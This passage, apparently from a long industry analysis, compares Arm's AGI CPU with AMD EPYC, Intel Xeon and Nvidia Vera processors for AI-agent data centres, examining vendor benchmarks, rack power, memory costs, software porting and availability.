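The EPYC 9755 is a reasonable choice for the comparison. It has 128 cores to the Arm chip's 136, so the comparison isn't mainly about which company fits more cores on a chip. It is also almost a standard point of comparison, since Intel has tested a Xeon against it and Nvidia has compared its own CPU with a 128-core EPYC of the same generation. If Downing is right about OpenAI's dots, EPYC processors also run real agents, though those processors may not be 9755s.

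Arm's comparison uses an AMD processor from 2024, but the core design in Arm's own chip is no newer. xpu.pub traces that core, Neoverse V3, to the Cortex-X4, a phone core Arm announced in 2023, and expects a successor to the AGI CPU with a newer core next year. Arm's chip does use a newer manufacturing process and newer memory than AMD's.

A better objection is that AMD sells a more suitable processor from the same generation, the EPYC 9965. It has 192 cores and the same 500 W rating, and AMD chose it for a rack with limited power. Arm evidently had access to one, because it used one in the sandbox test that 陶 describes.

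AMD launched the EPYC 9006 series, code-named Venice, on 23 July, almost three months before Arm's results came out. TSMC makes it on a 2 nm process, a generation ahead of Arm's 3 nm, so AMD now has the manufacturing advantage that Arm had over the EPYC 9755.

### What could a buyer choose in late 2026?

The power figures for the rivals come from AMD, which collected them for its own comparison.

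| Processor | Cores | Rated power | Watts per core | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 300 W | 2.2 | Announced March 2026 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 128 | 500 W | 3.9 | On sale since 2024 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 | 500 W | 2.6 | On sale since 2024 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 ("Venice") | 256 | 600 W | 2.3 | Launched July 2026 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 500 W | 3.9 | On sale since 2024 |
| Intel Xeon 6990E+ | 288 | 450 W | 1.6 | Announced June 2026 |
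| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 450 W | 5.1 | In full production since June 2026 |

Arm's 44% advantage in watts per core over the 9755 shrinks to about 6% against the 9996, and Intel's newest chip uses fewer watts per core than either Arm's chip or the 9996. With the fastest modules it supports, the 9996 can also match Arm's memory bandwidth per core. AMD rates it at up to 1.6 TB/s, or 6.4 GB/s per core, compared with 6.2 GB/s for Arm.

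Intel sells two kinds of Xeon. The 6980P has large, fast cores, while the Xeon 6+ has up to 288 small, efficient ones. Intel announced the Xeon 6+ on 1 June, according to ASBIS's *Intel Puts Agentic AI to Work with Xeon 6+* (2026). Nvidia's Arm-based CPU, Vera, has relatively few cores by contrast. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia presents it as a chip for the highest single-thread speed rather than for massively parallel work.

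Buyers may not receive a processor soon after it launches. The outlet that published 郑's article reported on 29 September that lead times for CPUs had stretched to 25–30 weeks. A buyer who ordered that day might have to wait until spring 2027, so an older processor that is in stock could be a more realistic rival than Venice.

### AMD's tests of July 2026

AMD also published its own agent tests on the day it launched Venice. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's work into stages and leaves out the main model, which runs on accelerators. The numbers below are speeds relative to Intel's Xeon 6980P. Graviton5 is Amazon's newest server processor, with 192 cores.

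| Stage and test | EPYC 9755 | EPYC 9965 | EPYC 9996 | Graviton5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving requests and sending answers (the web server NGINX) | 1.76 | 2.39 | 2.83 | 1.51 |
| Preparing context, planning and checking (TPCx-AI, a set of machine-learning jobs) | 1.54 | 2.01 | 3.45 | 1.41 |
| Similarity search (FAISS) | 1.17 | 1.49 | 2.38 | 0.38 |
| Business tools (MySQL, Redis and MongoDB databases) | 1.11 | 1.69 | 2.65 | 1.31 |
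| Short-lived tools (replayed agent sessions) | 1.30 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.41 |
| Geometric mean | 1.36 | 1.82 | 2.74 | 1.08 |

In the most interesting of these tests, the replay test, AMD gave a leading model a task, recorded every command the model issued, and turned the record into a script that each processor then ran exactly. The five scripts covered software development, compressing context, security, editing images, and reading documents into a searchable store. All five ran at once, each as a single-threaded process. AMD kept adding copies until the total output stopped rising, and ran each number of copies for 180 seconds.

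Unlike Arm's method, AMD's test set no limit on how long a session could take. It counted only total output, which favours processors with multithreading, and AMD had multithreading switched on.

To test databases, AMD divided each machine into virtual machines with 32 virtual processors each. Each virtual machine ran two MySQL workloads (one of many small transactions, one of large analytical queries), two Redis workloads and one MongoDB workload, in varying order. This is a broader database test than Arm's single MySQL result.

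AMD published its software versions and most hardware settings, which makes the results easier to challenge. All the machines had one processor and ran the same version of Linux. The 9755, the 9965 and the Xeon used DDR5-6400 memory, and the 9996 used DDR5-8000. AMD rented the Graviton5 from Amazon and left its settings at their defaults.

Some of those choices hurt Intel. The 6980P can use faster memory than AMD gave it. In its launch footnotes, AMD cites a published result for the same Xeon with memory running at 8,800 million transfers per second. The 9996 didn't get its fastest memory either. AMD also includes a small language model among the tests for the planning stage, but the footnote with that stage's results lists only TPCx-AI. Intel says its Xeon does best at running language models.

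The results also fall somewhat short of AMD's forecast. Venice was 1.5 times as fast as the 9965 in the July tests, while AMD had estimated about 1.7 times in June. The two figures cover different programs, so this is only a mild correction.

### A relative of Arm's chip

AMD tested Graviton5, another Neoverse processor, rather than the AGI CPU. Each Graviton5 core runs one thread, and AMD lists the chip with the same DDR5-8800 memory that Arm's chip supports. Graviton5 finished 21% behind the EPYC 9755, although it has 50% more cores.

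That deficit comes entirely from the similarity search test, where Graviton5 did only about a third of the EPYC's work. Without that test, the two processors tie. Arm's average similarly depends heavily on one unusual result, fastText, but that result helps Arm.

AMD's search result also seems inconsistent with Arm's, which put the AGI CPU just 5% behind on Milvus, a program that does a similar job to the one AMD tested. AMD chose a small collection of a million items and compressed each to 64 bytes, for a total of 64 MB. Searching data in that format suits the EPYC's wide arithmetic units much better than searching tens of gigabytes of uncompressed vectors would. Arm's result is probably more relevant to an operator with a huge collection, and AMD's to one with many small collections.

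Graviton5 allows a rough and rather harsh check of Arm's claim. If the AGI CPU did the same work per core as Graviton5, but with 136 cores instead of Graviton5's 192, it would do about 71% of the EPYC 9755's work without similarity search and 56% with it. Arm measured 120%. The AGI CPU should do better per core than Graviton5, because it may well run at a higher clock speed and fewer cores share its memory. Amazon's default settings may also have held Graviton5 back. Still, these differences would have to account for a large gap, and a test of the AGI CPU on AMD's workloads could easily show it behind the EPYC per processor.

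The two racks would be close in performance even on AMD's choice of programs and with an unflattering stand-in for the AGI CPU. With 1.66 times as many servers, Arm's rack would deliver 1.17 times the performance of AMD's without similarity search and 0.93 times with it.

### Intel's and Nvidia's tests

Intel compared its Xeon 6980P with the same EPYC 9755 that Arm used, and found the Xeon up to 2.8 times as fast at running language models, such as Meta's Llama, on the CPU itself. The 2.8 figure came from a test in which the model wrote titles for documents. Intel raised the number of simultaneous requests until more than a tenth of the tokens took longer than 100 milliseconds, and compared the processors' throughput at that limit.

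In AMD's tests the 9755 was 1.36 times as fast as the 6980P, the opposite of Intel's result for the same two processors. Both results can be right, because Xeon cores contain AMX, special units for multiplying matrices. Matrix multiplication is most of what a language model does, but AMX is of little use to a web server or MySQL. Most operators run large models on accelerators, so Intel's result applies mainly to small models that sort requests or check answers, and to companies without accelerators.

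Intel has also promoted Xeon 6 for agents on Google's cloud, reporting "2.0x faster reasoning initiation" and 47% higher "decision-making throughput". The first phrase probably refers to the wait for a model's first token. Both appear to be measurements of language models, described in agent terms.

Nvidia makes a claim much closer to Arm's. It says Vera delivers more than 1.8 times the competition's performance when running sandboxes under full load. It credits Vera's cores, its fast memory and a single mesh that connects all the cores, so data doesn't have to cross between chiplets. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* gives the same 1.8 figure for agent workloads in SPEC 2026, a new suite of standard benchmarks, and identifies the competing processor as a 128-core EPYC "Turin".

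AMD had already published a very different estimate in June. Its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) models a 100 kW rack much as Arm models its 24 kW one, and puts the EPYC 9965's performance at 2.37 times Vera's. The six tests cover general integer computing, Java, web serving, Redis, Memcached (a cache) and MySQL. The ratio ranges from 1.6 in general computing to 2.9 in Java.

AMD estimated Vera's results rather than testing it. It multiplied all its results for Nvidia's previous CPU, Grace, by 1.63, the average improvement that the website Phoronix had measured for Vera. Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* points out that AMD didn't build the racks either, and objects to multiplying one server's speed by the number of servers, because connections between servers and limits on heat and power start to matter. Arm's calculation also assumes that speed grows in proportion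 to the number of servers. The objection matters for a database spread over many machines, but much less for agents in separate sandboxes, since each server can work alone.

The factor of 1.63 is the weaker point. AMD took it from a Phoronix review in which Vera beat Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P by 55%, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reports. Yet in AMD's model, a server with two 6980Ps does about 1.7 times as much work as a server with two Veras. The results probably differ because Phoronix averaged many programs, some of which can't keep a large number of cores busy. A 64-core EPYC comfortably beat the 128-core Xeon in the same review. AMD applied that average to tests that use every core, so Vera's true gain in those tests might be larger or smaller than 1.63.

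### Every maker wins its own tests

| Maker and date | Workloads | Opponents | Unit of comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, October 2026 | Databases, text sorting, coding tasks and others | EPYC 9755 | Modelled 24 kW rack | AGI CPU, by 1.99 |
| AMD, June 2026 | Integer computing, Java, web, caches, MySQL | Vera, Xeon 6980P | Modelled 100 kW rack | EPYC 9965, by 2.37 over Vera |
| AMD, July 2026 | Web, machine learning, search, databases, replayed tools | Xeon 6980P, Graviton5 | One processor | EPYC 9996, by 2.74 over the Xeon |
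| Intel | Language models on the CPU | EPYC 9755 | Throughput within 100 ms per token | Xeon 6980P, by up to 2.8 |
| Nvidia | Sandboxes and SPEC's agent workloads | 128-core EPYC "Turin" | CPU against CPU, fully loaded | Vera, by about 1.8 |

彦秋 blames the disagreement on differences in workloads, machine setup and how the testers combine results. Each company has also picked a measure that suits its chip. Arm's chip has the lowest power rating, so Arm measures performance per watt. AMD's has many threads, so AMD measures total output. Intel tests the one job for which it has special hardware, and Nvidia emphasises how fast each sandbox runs.

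The chips chosen for comparison are just as convenient for the vendors. In Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon*, analyst Brendan Burke writes that AMD "picked the Intel chip that loses" by testing against the 128-core Xeon 6980P instead of the 288-core Xeon 6+, which competes with AMD on density. Arm could face a similar criticism for comparing its CPU with the EPYC 9755 instead of the EPYC 9965.

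AMD's and Nvidia's figures for Vera are harder to reconcile. Combining AMD's June and July figures would make an EPYC 9755 about twice as fast as Vera, while Nvidia says Vera is 1.8 times as fast as a processor of that kind. It is hard to believe that the difference between sandbox and database work explains a nearly fourfold gap. AMD's number for Vera is more doubtful, because AMD derived it from a different chip.

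### Arm's rack against newer rivals

Anyone can repeat Arm's rack calculation for other processors using the makers' figures. The table assumes that AMD's and Nvidia's ratios also hold on Arm's seven tests, and that each rival's server uses 700 W outside its two processors, as in Arm's model. It keeps 500 W of the rack's 24 kW in reserve, which reproduces the reported 13 servers for the EPYC 9755.

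| Opponent | Work per processor (EPYC 9755 = 1) | Servers in 24 kW | Arm's rack ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9755 | 1 | 13 | 1.99 |
| Xeon 6980P | 0.74 (AMD) | 13 | 2.7 |
| EPYC 9965 | 1.34 (AMD) | 13 | 1.5 |
| EPYC 9996 | 2.01 (AMD) | 11–12 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Vera | 1.8 (Nvidia) | 14–16 | 0.9–1.0 |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about how much power each server draws. In AMD's June model, a Venice server draws about 20% more than a 9965 server, so a rack could power only 11 of them. A Vera server draws less in that model than the 700 W assumption implies, which would allow 16 per rack.

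Arm's per-rack lead over the 9965 looks fairly safe, but the 9965 would be about 12% faster per processor, so Arm's whole advantage would come from using less power. Arm's remaining lead over the 9996 is too small to rely on. Without fastText, the ratio would lie between 0.97 and 1.06.

An owner could also run Venice more slowly. When AMD estimates how many agents Venice supports per watt, it uses a 256-core processor at 400 W, although the 9996 ran at 600 W in the performance tests. In the idealised case where power falls with the cube of the clock speed, cutting 600 W to 400 W would reduce the speed by about 13% and let 15 servers fit in the rack. That rack would perform as well as Arm's. Slowing Arm's processors too would restore a little of Arm's advantage.

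The result in the Vera row depends on whether one uses Nvidia's estimate for Vera or AMD's. With AMD's, Arm's rack would do more than three times as much work as a Vera rack.

The rack would fit fourteen Xeon 6+ servers with two 450 W processors each. To match Arm, each processor would have to do 1.85 times the work of an EPYC 9755, so each of its 288 small cores would need to do about 82% as much as one of AMD's large ones. That is a demanding target for an efficiency core, but one might meet it on a program that makes little use of large cores.

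### Tests by outsiders

Published measurements of the AGI CPU still seem to come from Arm and its partners. In April, xpu.pub noted that Arm had neither released standard benchmarks nor supplied systems for others to test. Several manufacturers have since released servers with the chip, according to 彦秋, so a reviewer should now be able to get one. The university experiments by Raj and colleagues and by Adiletta and colleagues used Intel processors.

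Roach's GPU-free benchmark of 29 October doesn't belong to a chip maker. Running it on both an AGI CPU and an EPYC would be the first check of Arm's lead with a test that Arm didn't help design.

Vera has had more outside attention than the AGI CPU, and its results give some idea of what to expect. Phoronix found it 10% faster on average than the EPYC 9575F, a 64-core processor that reaches 5 GHz. Nvidia says Vera sustained 90% of its theoretical memory bandwidth in one of Phoronix's tests. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had selected the results that Phoronix published, so they could flatter Vera even if Phoronix measured them honestly.

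Customers have tested Nvidia's Vera processor on their own work. The search company Perplexity finished sandbox jobs 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on its existing x86 machines, and started many sandboxes at once 1.9 times as fast, according to Futurum Group. DeepInfra, which runs AI models for other companies, replayed real traffic through its own agent on Vera and three processors from AMD and Intel. StorageNewsletter's *Benchmark Study from DeepInfra Confirms Nvidia Vera CPU Outperforms Leading CPUs* reports that Vera was the fastest in every category, by up to 2.2 times in orchestration.

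Such tests have the great strength of using realistic work. But Perplexity's baseline was the hardware it already had in production, which a new chip normally beats. DeepInfra's comparison is more useful because it tested all four processors under identical conditions. A similar test of the AGI CPU, run by Meta for example, would help a buyer more than another average over seven programs.

### Helion and the trouble with counting cores

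In October AMD also announced Helion, a complete rack for agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*, reports that it holds up to 32,768 CPU cores and 16 GPUs, and notes that AMD's presentation did not cover power or cooling. A headline on the site that carried 郑's article describes one version with only CPUs and another that mixes CPUs and GPUs, so a single rack may not reach both maximums.

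Helion would have more than five times as many cores as Arm's 24 kW rack, which holds between 5,712 and 6,256, but that comparison means little without accounting for Helion's power. If AMD uses its 256-core processors, Helion needs 128 of them, which draw 77 kW at 600 W each, before any memory, network cards or pumps. Assuming 700 W for the rest of each two-processor server, the total is about 120 kW, five times that of Arm's rack. Five of Arm's racks would hold 28,560 to 31,280 cores, nearly as many as Helion.

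If Helion drew 160 kW, the same power would run 38,000 to 42,000 of Arm's cores, and Arm would be ahead. The missing figure for Helion's actual power draw therefore determines which design supports more cores in a building with limited power.

Other companies advertise core counts in the same way. The last column is the rated power of the processors alone.

| Liquid-cooled rack | Cores | Processors | Power of the processors |
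|---|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU (Supermicro) | 45,696 | 336 | 101 kW |
| Intel Xeon 6+ (Foxconn) | 36,864 | 128 | 58 kW |
| AMD Helion | 32,768 | 128 | 77 kW |
| Nvidia Vera | 22,528 | 256 | 115 kW |

Arm's rack has the most cores, but it also has a 200 kW power budget. Nvidia's has the fewest cores and needs the most power for its processors, because each core is large and fast. Core count doesn't measure how much work each core does, and one of Nvidia's Vera cores should do far more than one of Intel's efficiency cores.

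A rack can have room for more servers than its power limit allows, as AMD's June announcement illustrates. AMD wrote that a standard liquid-cooled rack can hold more than 27,000 cores of the 9965's generation, next to a performance comparison for a 100 kW rack. That many cores would require at least 70 two-processor servers. They would need about 120 kW at 1,700 W each, the figure in Arm's model for a server with two 500 W EPYCs. The 27,000-core rack is therefore probably not the one in the performance comparison.

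Counts of agents have the same weakness. According to Futurum Group, Intel claims that a Xeon 6+ rack can run up to 150,000 agents. If that is the 36,864-core rack, the claim works out to up to about four agents per core, while Malhotra thinks a core may be able to serve only one or two coding agents promptly. Intel's number could be right for personal assistants that spend most of the day waiting, but far too high for agents that compile software.

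## What would a data-centre operator gain by choosing the Arm racks?

An operator with enough work to fill 100 racks of EPYC 9755 servers would need 51 Arm racks at the published ratio of 1.99. At 24 kW per rack, running 49 fewer racks would free 1,176 kW. The table shows the same calculation with the estimated ratios for two other AMD processors, using the higher estimate for the EPYC 9996.

| Processor in the 100 racks | Rack ratio | Arm racks needed | Power freed | Electricity saved in five years | AGI CPUs to replace 100 processors |
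|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9755 | 1.99 | 51 | 1,176 kW | $4.1 million | 83 |
| EPYC 9965 | 1.5 | 67 | 792 kW | $2.8 million | 112 |
| EPYC 9996 | 1.2 | 84 | 384 kW | $1.3 million | 168 |

The savings exclude cooling and assume that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and that every rack runs at its limit all year. Five years is the replacement cycle Haas suggested to investors in March, according to Arm's transcript.

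An operator whose site has run out of power gains the most. It can do 1.99 times the work of its EPYC 9755 racks on the same grid connection, but it has to buy about 66% more servers. An operator short of money gains less, because replacing 100 EPYC 9755s still takes 83 Arm processors, each of which needs memory and a share of a server. Compared with the EPYC 9996, that operator would have to buy two-thirds more processors to save a sixth of the power.

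If floor space is the limit, the operator's gain depends on the chassis. With conventional two-unit servers, the gain is only Arm's 20% lead per processor.

### Would Arm save $10 billion per gigawatt?

At the launch, Arm made the much larger claim of up to $10 billion in capital savings per gigawatt of AI data centre, according to Techzine.

When an investor asked where the number came from, Haas gave only an outline. A gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion, he said, agents will raise its CPU cores from 30 million to 120 million, and Arm's cores use about half the power of x86 ones. He first said this came to $20 billion, then corrected himself to $10 billion. The power ratings of the AGI CPU and the EPYC 9755 happen to reproduce the lower figure:

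- Power saved: 120 million cores × (3.9 W − 2.2 W) ≈ 204 MW
- Value at $50 billion per gigawatt: 0.204 × $50 billion ≈ $10.2 billion

This probably isn't Arm's exact formula, but it shows how much the saving depends on the inputs. With today's 30 million cores, the saving falls to about $2.6 billion. Against the EPYC 9996, which needs 2.3 W per core, it falls to about $0.8 billion even with 120 million cores.

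Valuing the saved power at $50 billion per gigawatt is also questionable, because much of that sum pays for accelerators. An operator who needs 204 MW less for CPUs can build a smaller site with the same accelerators, saving on the building, cooling and electrical equipment. If those items made up a quarter of the $50 billion, the saving would be about $2.6 billion. Alternatively, the operator can fill the spare 204 MW with more accelerators, which may be very profitable but raises capital spending.

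The comparison also assumes an x86 data centre that few people would build. At 1,700 W per two-processor EPYC server, its 120 million cores would need about 800 MW, leaving only a fifth of the gigawatt for accelerators. Even Arm's 36 kW racks would need about 530 MW for the same number of cores. In *Arm's $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design*, Burke (2026) also calculated that CPUs would take most of the power and suggested that the forecast may reflect Meta's unusual needs.

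Burke attributes the $10 billion to a third-party analysis, although Haas described it as Arm's own reasoning. Burke's employer, Futurum Group, launched Signal65. Futurum discloses that it works for many of the companies it writes about, but the disclosure under Burke's article doesn't mention Signal65.

### The chip may cost less than its memory

Arm doesn't publish a price for the AGI CPU. Drew Henry, who runs its robotics and automotive business, told investors that prices vary by customer and that an equivalent x86 chip costs "just shy of $2,000". He said Arm's price was probably not far from that. It is unclear which chip he meant, since AMD listed the EPYC 9755 at almost $13,000 when it launched in 2024, though large buyers pay far less than list prices. ITPro noted that the terms of Meta's deal aren't public either.

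At $2,000, the processor could easily be one of the cheaper parts of the server. Arm's reference design has twelve 64 GB memory modules for each processor, and together they cost more than the processor if each module costs over about $170.

Memory has become expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint for DRAM, the type of memory in these modules. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. That average includes the special memory in accelerators, so the increase for server modules may have been different.

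At twelve per processor, the 21 servers in the Arm rack need 504 of these modules and the 13 in the AMD rack need 312. If a module costs $1,000, the extra 192 would cost $192,000 per rack, while the 16 extra processors would cost only $32,000 at Henry's rough price. The operator gets nearly twice the work for this money, but a comparison based only on power omits the extra cost.

The memory bill for a fixed amount of work depends on how much memory the agents need. If 10,000 agents need 4 GB each, they need 40 TB in total on either company's processors. An operator whose servers run out of memory before they run out of processing power might do better to put larger memory modules in existing EPYC servers than to buy faster CPUs.

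Memory may not get cheaper soon, so waiting to buy may not help. In *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, Li (2026) expected contract prices for server modules to rise by more than 30% in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce forecast a further rise of 10–15% for general-purpose DRAM in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Its quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to another 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint is more optimistic, expecting prices to stabilise around mid-2027.

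Large cloud companies have some protection from rising memory prices. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases. Even so, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. A small operator without such an agreement is probably worse off.

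### Moving software from x86

How hard it is to move a program from x86 to Arm depends mostly on whether the operator has the source code.

Programs in Python, Java or JavaScript usually move easily, because the software that runs them already exists for Arm. Programs in languages such as C++, Go or Rust need recompiling, which often takes little more than a changed setting and a new round of tests. The difficult cases include:

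- commercial software whose maker offers no Arm version
- code that uses x86 instructions directly, often to speed up arithmetic or compression
- programs with many threads that happen to work because x86 processors are stricter about the order in which other cores see changes to memory

Container images built only for x86 also have to be rebuilt for Arm. If a customer's program normally runs on x86, a coding agent that tests it on Arm could miss a fault or find one that the customer would never see. An operator might want to keep some x86 servers for that testing.

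Operators that already use Arm report that software can be moved to it on a large scale. According to Arm, Google had moved more than 30,000 applications by November 2025, including Gmail and YouTube, and intended to move most of its more than 100,000. But Google writes most of its own software and designs its own Arm chips, so it has the source code and a strong reason to move. A bank that depends on a twenty-year-old commercial package is unlikely to have either. Haas acknowledged to investors that Arm doesn't serve large parts of the enterprise market because of old software. Burke likewise cites decades of tuning for x86 and business platforms such as VMware as obstacles.

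Companies that already rent Arm servers in the cloud should find the change easy. Awad said at a press session in March (transcribed in Arm, 2026) that software tuned for one Neoverse chip "just works" on another. He also said Meta did much of its early porting on rented cloud servers before the AGI CPU existed. An x86 operator can do the same to learn what the move would cost before buying hardware.

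That cost is largely fixed, so it matters less to a big operator. If porting the software took ten engineers a year at $200,000 each, the $2 million bill would be about half of the $4.1 million that the 100-rack operator saves on electricity. With ten racks, the saving would be only about $0.4 million. An operator comparing Arm with the EPYC 9996 wouldn't recover the $2 million through electricity savings even with 100 racks.

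### What can an operator buy, and when?

Arm sells the processor but not complete racks. Mujtaba's *Arm Doubles AGI CPU Revenue Forecast to $2 Billion by 2028* lists ASRock, Lenovo, Quanta and Supermicro as makers of servers that customers can order. Small operators will probably have to buy from one of these companies, because Awad told investors that Arm is concentrating on the largest buyers and not "every mom-and-pop shop".

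An operator may have to wait for the servers after ordering them. According to Techzine, early systems were available at the launch, and broader availability was to follow in the second half of 2026. *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026) still reported plans to ship by the end of the year. In November, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026), Arm said the first commercial deliveries would come between January and March 2027, the last quarter of its 2027 financial year.

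Supply may be part of the reason. Arm's head of operations said in March that the company had secured its supply well, but Futurum Group's *Arm Q1 FY 2027* found in the summer that demand had exceeded the capacity Arm had reserved. Arm is now expanding that capacity. Orders already extend into 2027, so a new customer may have to wait behind Meta and others.

Buyers of other server CPUs also have to wait. If the wait is still the 25–30 weeks that the Chinese press reported in late September, a processor ordered in early December would arrive between late May and early July 2027. The wait may be getting shorter. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reported that the supply of server CPUs was improving, so cloud companies and server makers were ordering more memory for machines that run agents. Server memory remained scarce, and that could delay a new rack.

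### Who is using the chip?

Most of the well-known companies on Arm's customer list only plan to use the chip. Haas told investors that every company shown at the launch was a customer with orders to come, not just an evaluator, but that doesn't mean they are running the chip.

| Company | Intended use | What Arm or the company has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | CPUs alongside its own accelerators | Will deploy it |
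| OpenAI | Coordinating AI workloads | Will use it as its infrastructure grows |
| Oracle | Cloud service | "Coming to" Oracle's cloud |
| SAP | Servers for business software | Will build a system with it |
| Cloudflare | Servers for its global network | Commercial commitment |
| ByteDance | Sandboxes for agents, offered by its cloud division | Bringing the service to market |
| Verda | Cloud service | Deployment reported in April |

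Verda seems closest to having a running system. Ramirez's *From deployment to open standards* mentions a deployment there, but Awad's later *Arm expands AI infrastructure for the agentic era with AGI CPU* only lists Verda with OpenAI, Meta and Oracle among companies that "have been developing solutions" around the chip. Commercial deliveries haven't started, so any system now in use presumably contains early processors.

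The same statement describes agents running on Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt. Those are real services and good evidence that agents run well on Arm's designs, but they don't use the AGI CPU, so they can't be used to confirm how much power its servers need.

### Arm's sales and its licensees

Arm has therefore earned little from selling the chip so far. It forecast at the launch that the chip would bring in $1 billion in revenue in the financial year ending in March 2028. Mujtaba reported that customer demand for the 2027 and 2028 financial years together soon passed $2 billion, and Arm now expects up to $2 billion in revenue. At $2,000 each, that would buy a million processors, enough for slightly more than one gigawatt of the kind of data centre Haas forecasts.

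The target of $15 billion a year in chip revenue by the 2031 financial year is far more ambitious. Arm's total revenue in the quarter to September was $1.44 billion, or about $5.8 billion at an annual rate. Its finance chief, Jason Child, described chip revenue as starting at about $1 billion in 2028, doubling in each of the next two years and then slightly more than doubling. That would bring it to only $8–9 billion in 2031. The same growth would reach the target if it started from $2 billion.

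羅 (2026) reports in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* that Goldman Sachs kept its "sell" rating on Arm's shares after the November results and said investors will watch the supply of the AGI CPU. Sales will be easier to follow from the 2028 financial year, when Arm plans to report chip revenue separately.

TrendForce put x86 at nearly 90% of server CPUs in 2025, so Arm has plenty of business to win. Arm instead cites its share at the largest cloud companies, which it says rose from 15% in 2024 to over 50% in 2025 and will pass 60% by the end of 2026. Both figures can be right only if those companies bought roughly a fifth of all server CPUs, which seems low. TrendForce and Arm probably count differently, for example in how they treat the CPUs inside Nvidia's accelerator systems.

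Much of Arm's share comes from its licensees' own chips. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Oracle are using Arm’s in-house AGI CPU* points out that these licensees might have hoped to win Arm's new customers themselves. Burke thinks cloud companies could press Arm not to sell to their competitors. Haas told reporters that Arm's own chip team doesn't get new designs before outside customers do. Awad argued that licensees can mix their own chips with Arm's because the software is compatible.

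That compatibility also protects the operator if deliveries of the AGI CPU slip again, because software it has already ported can run on Arm servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft in the meantime.
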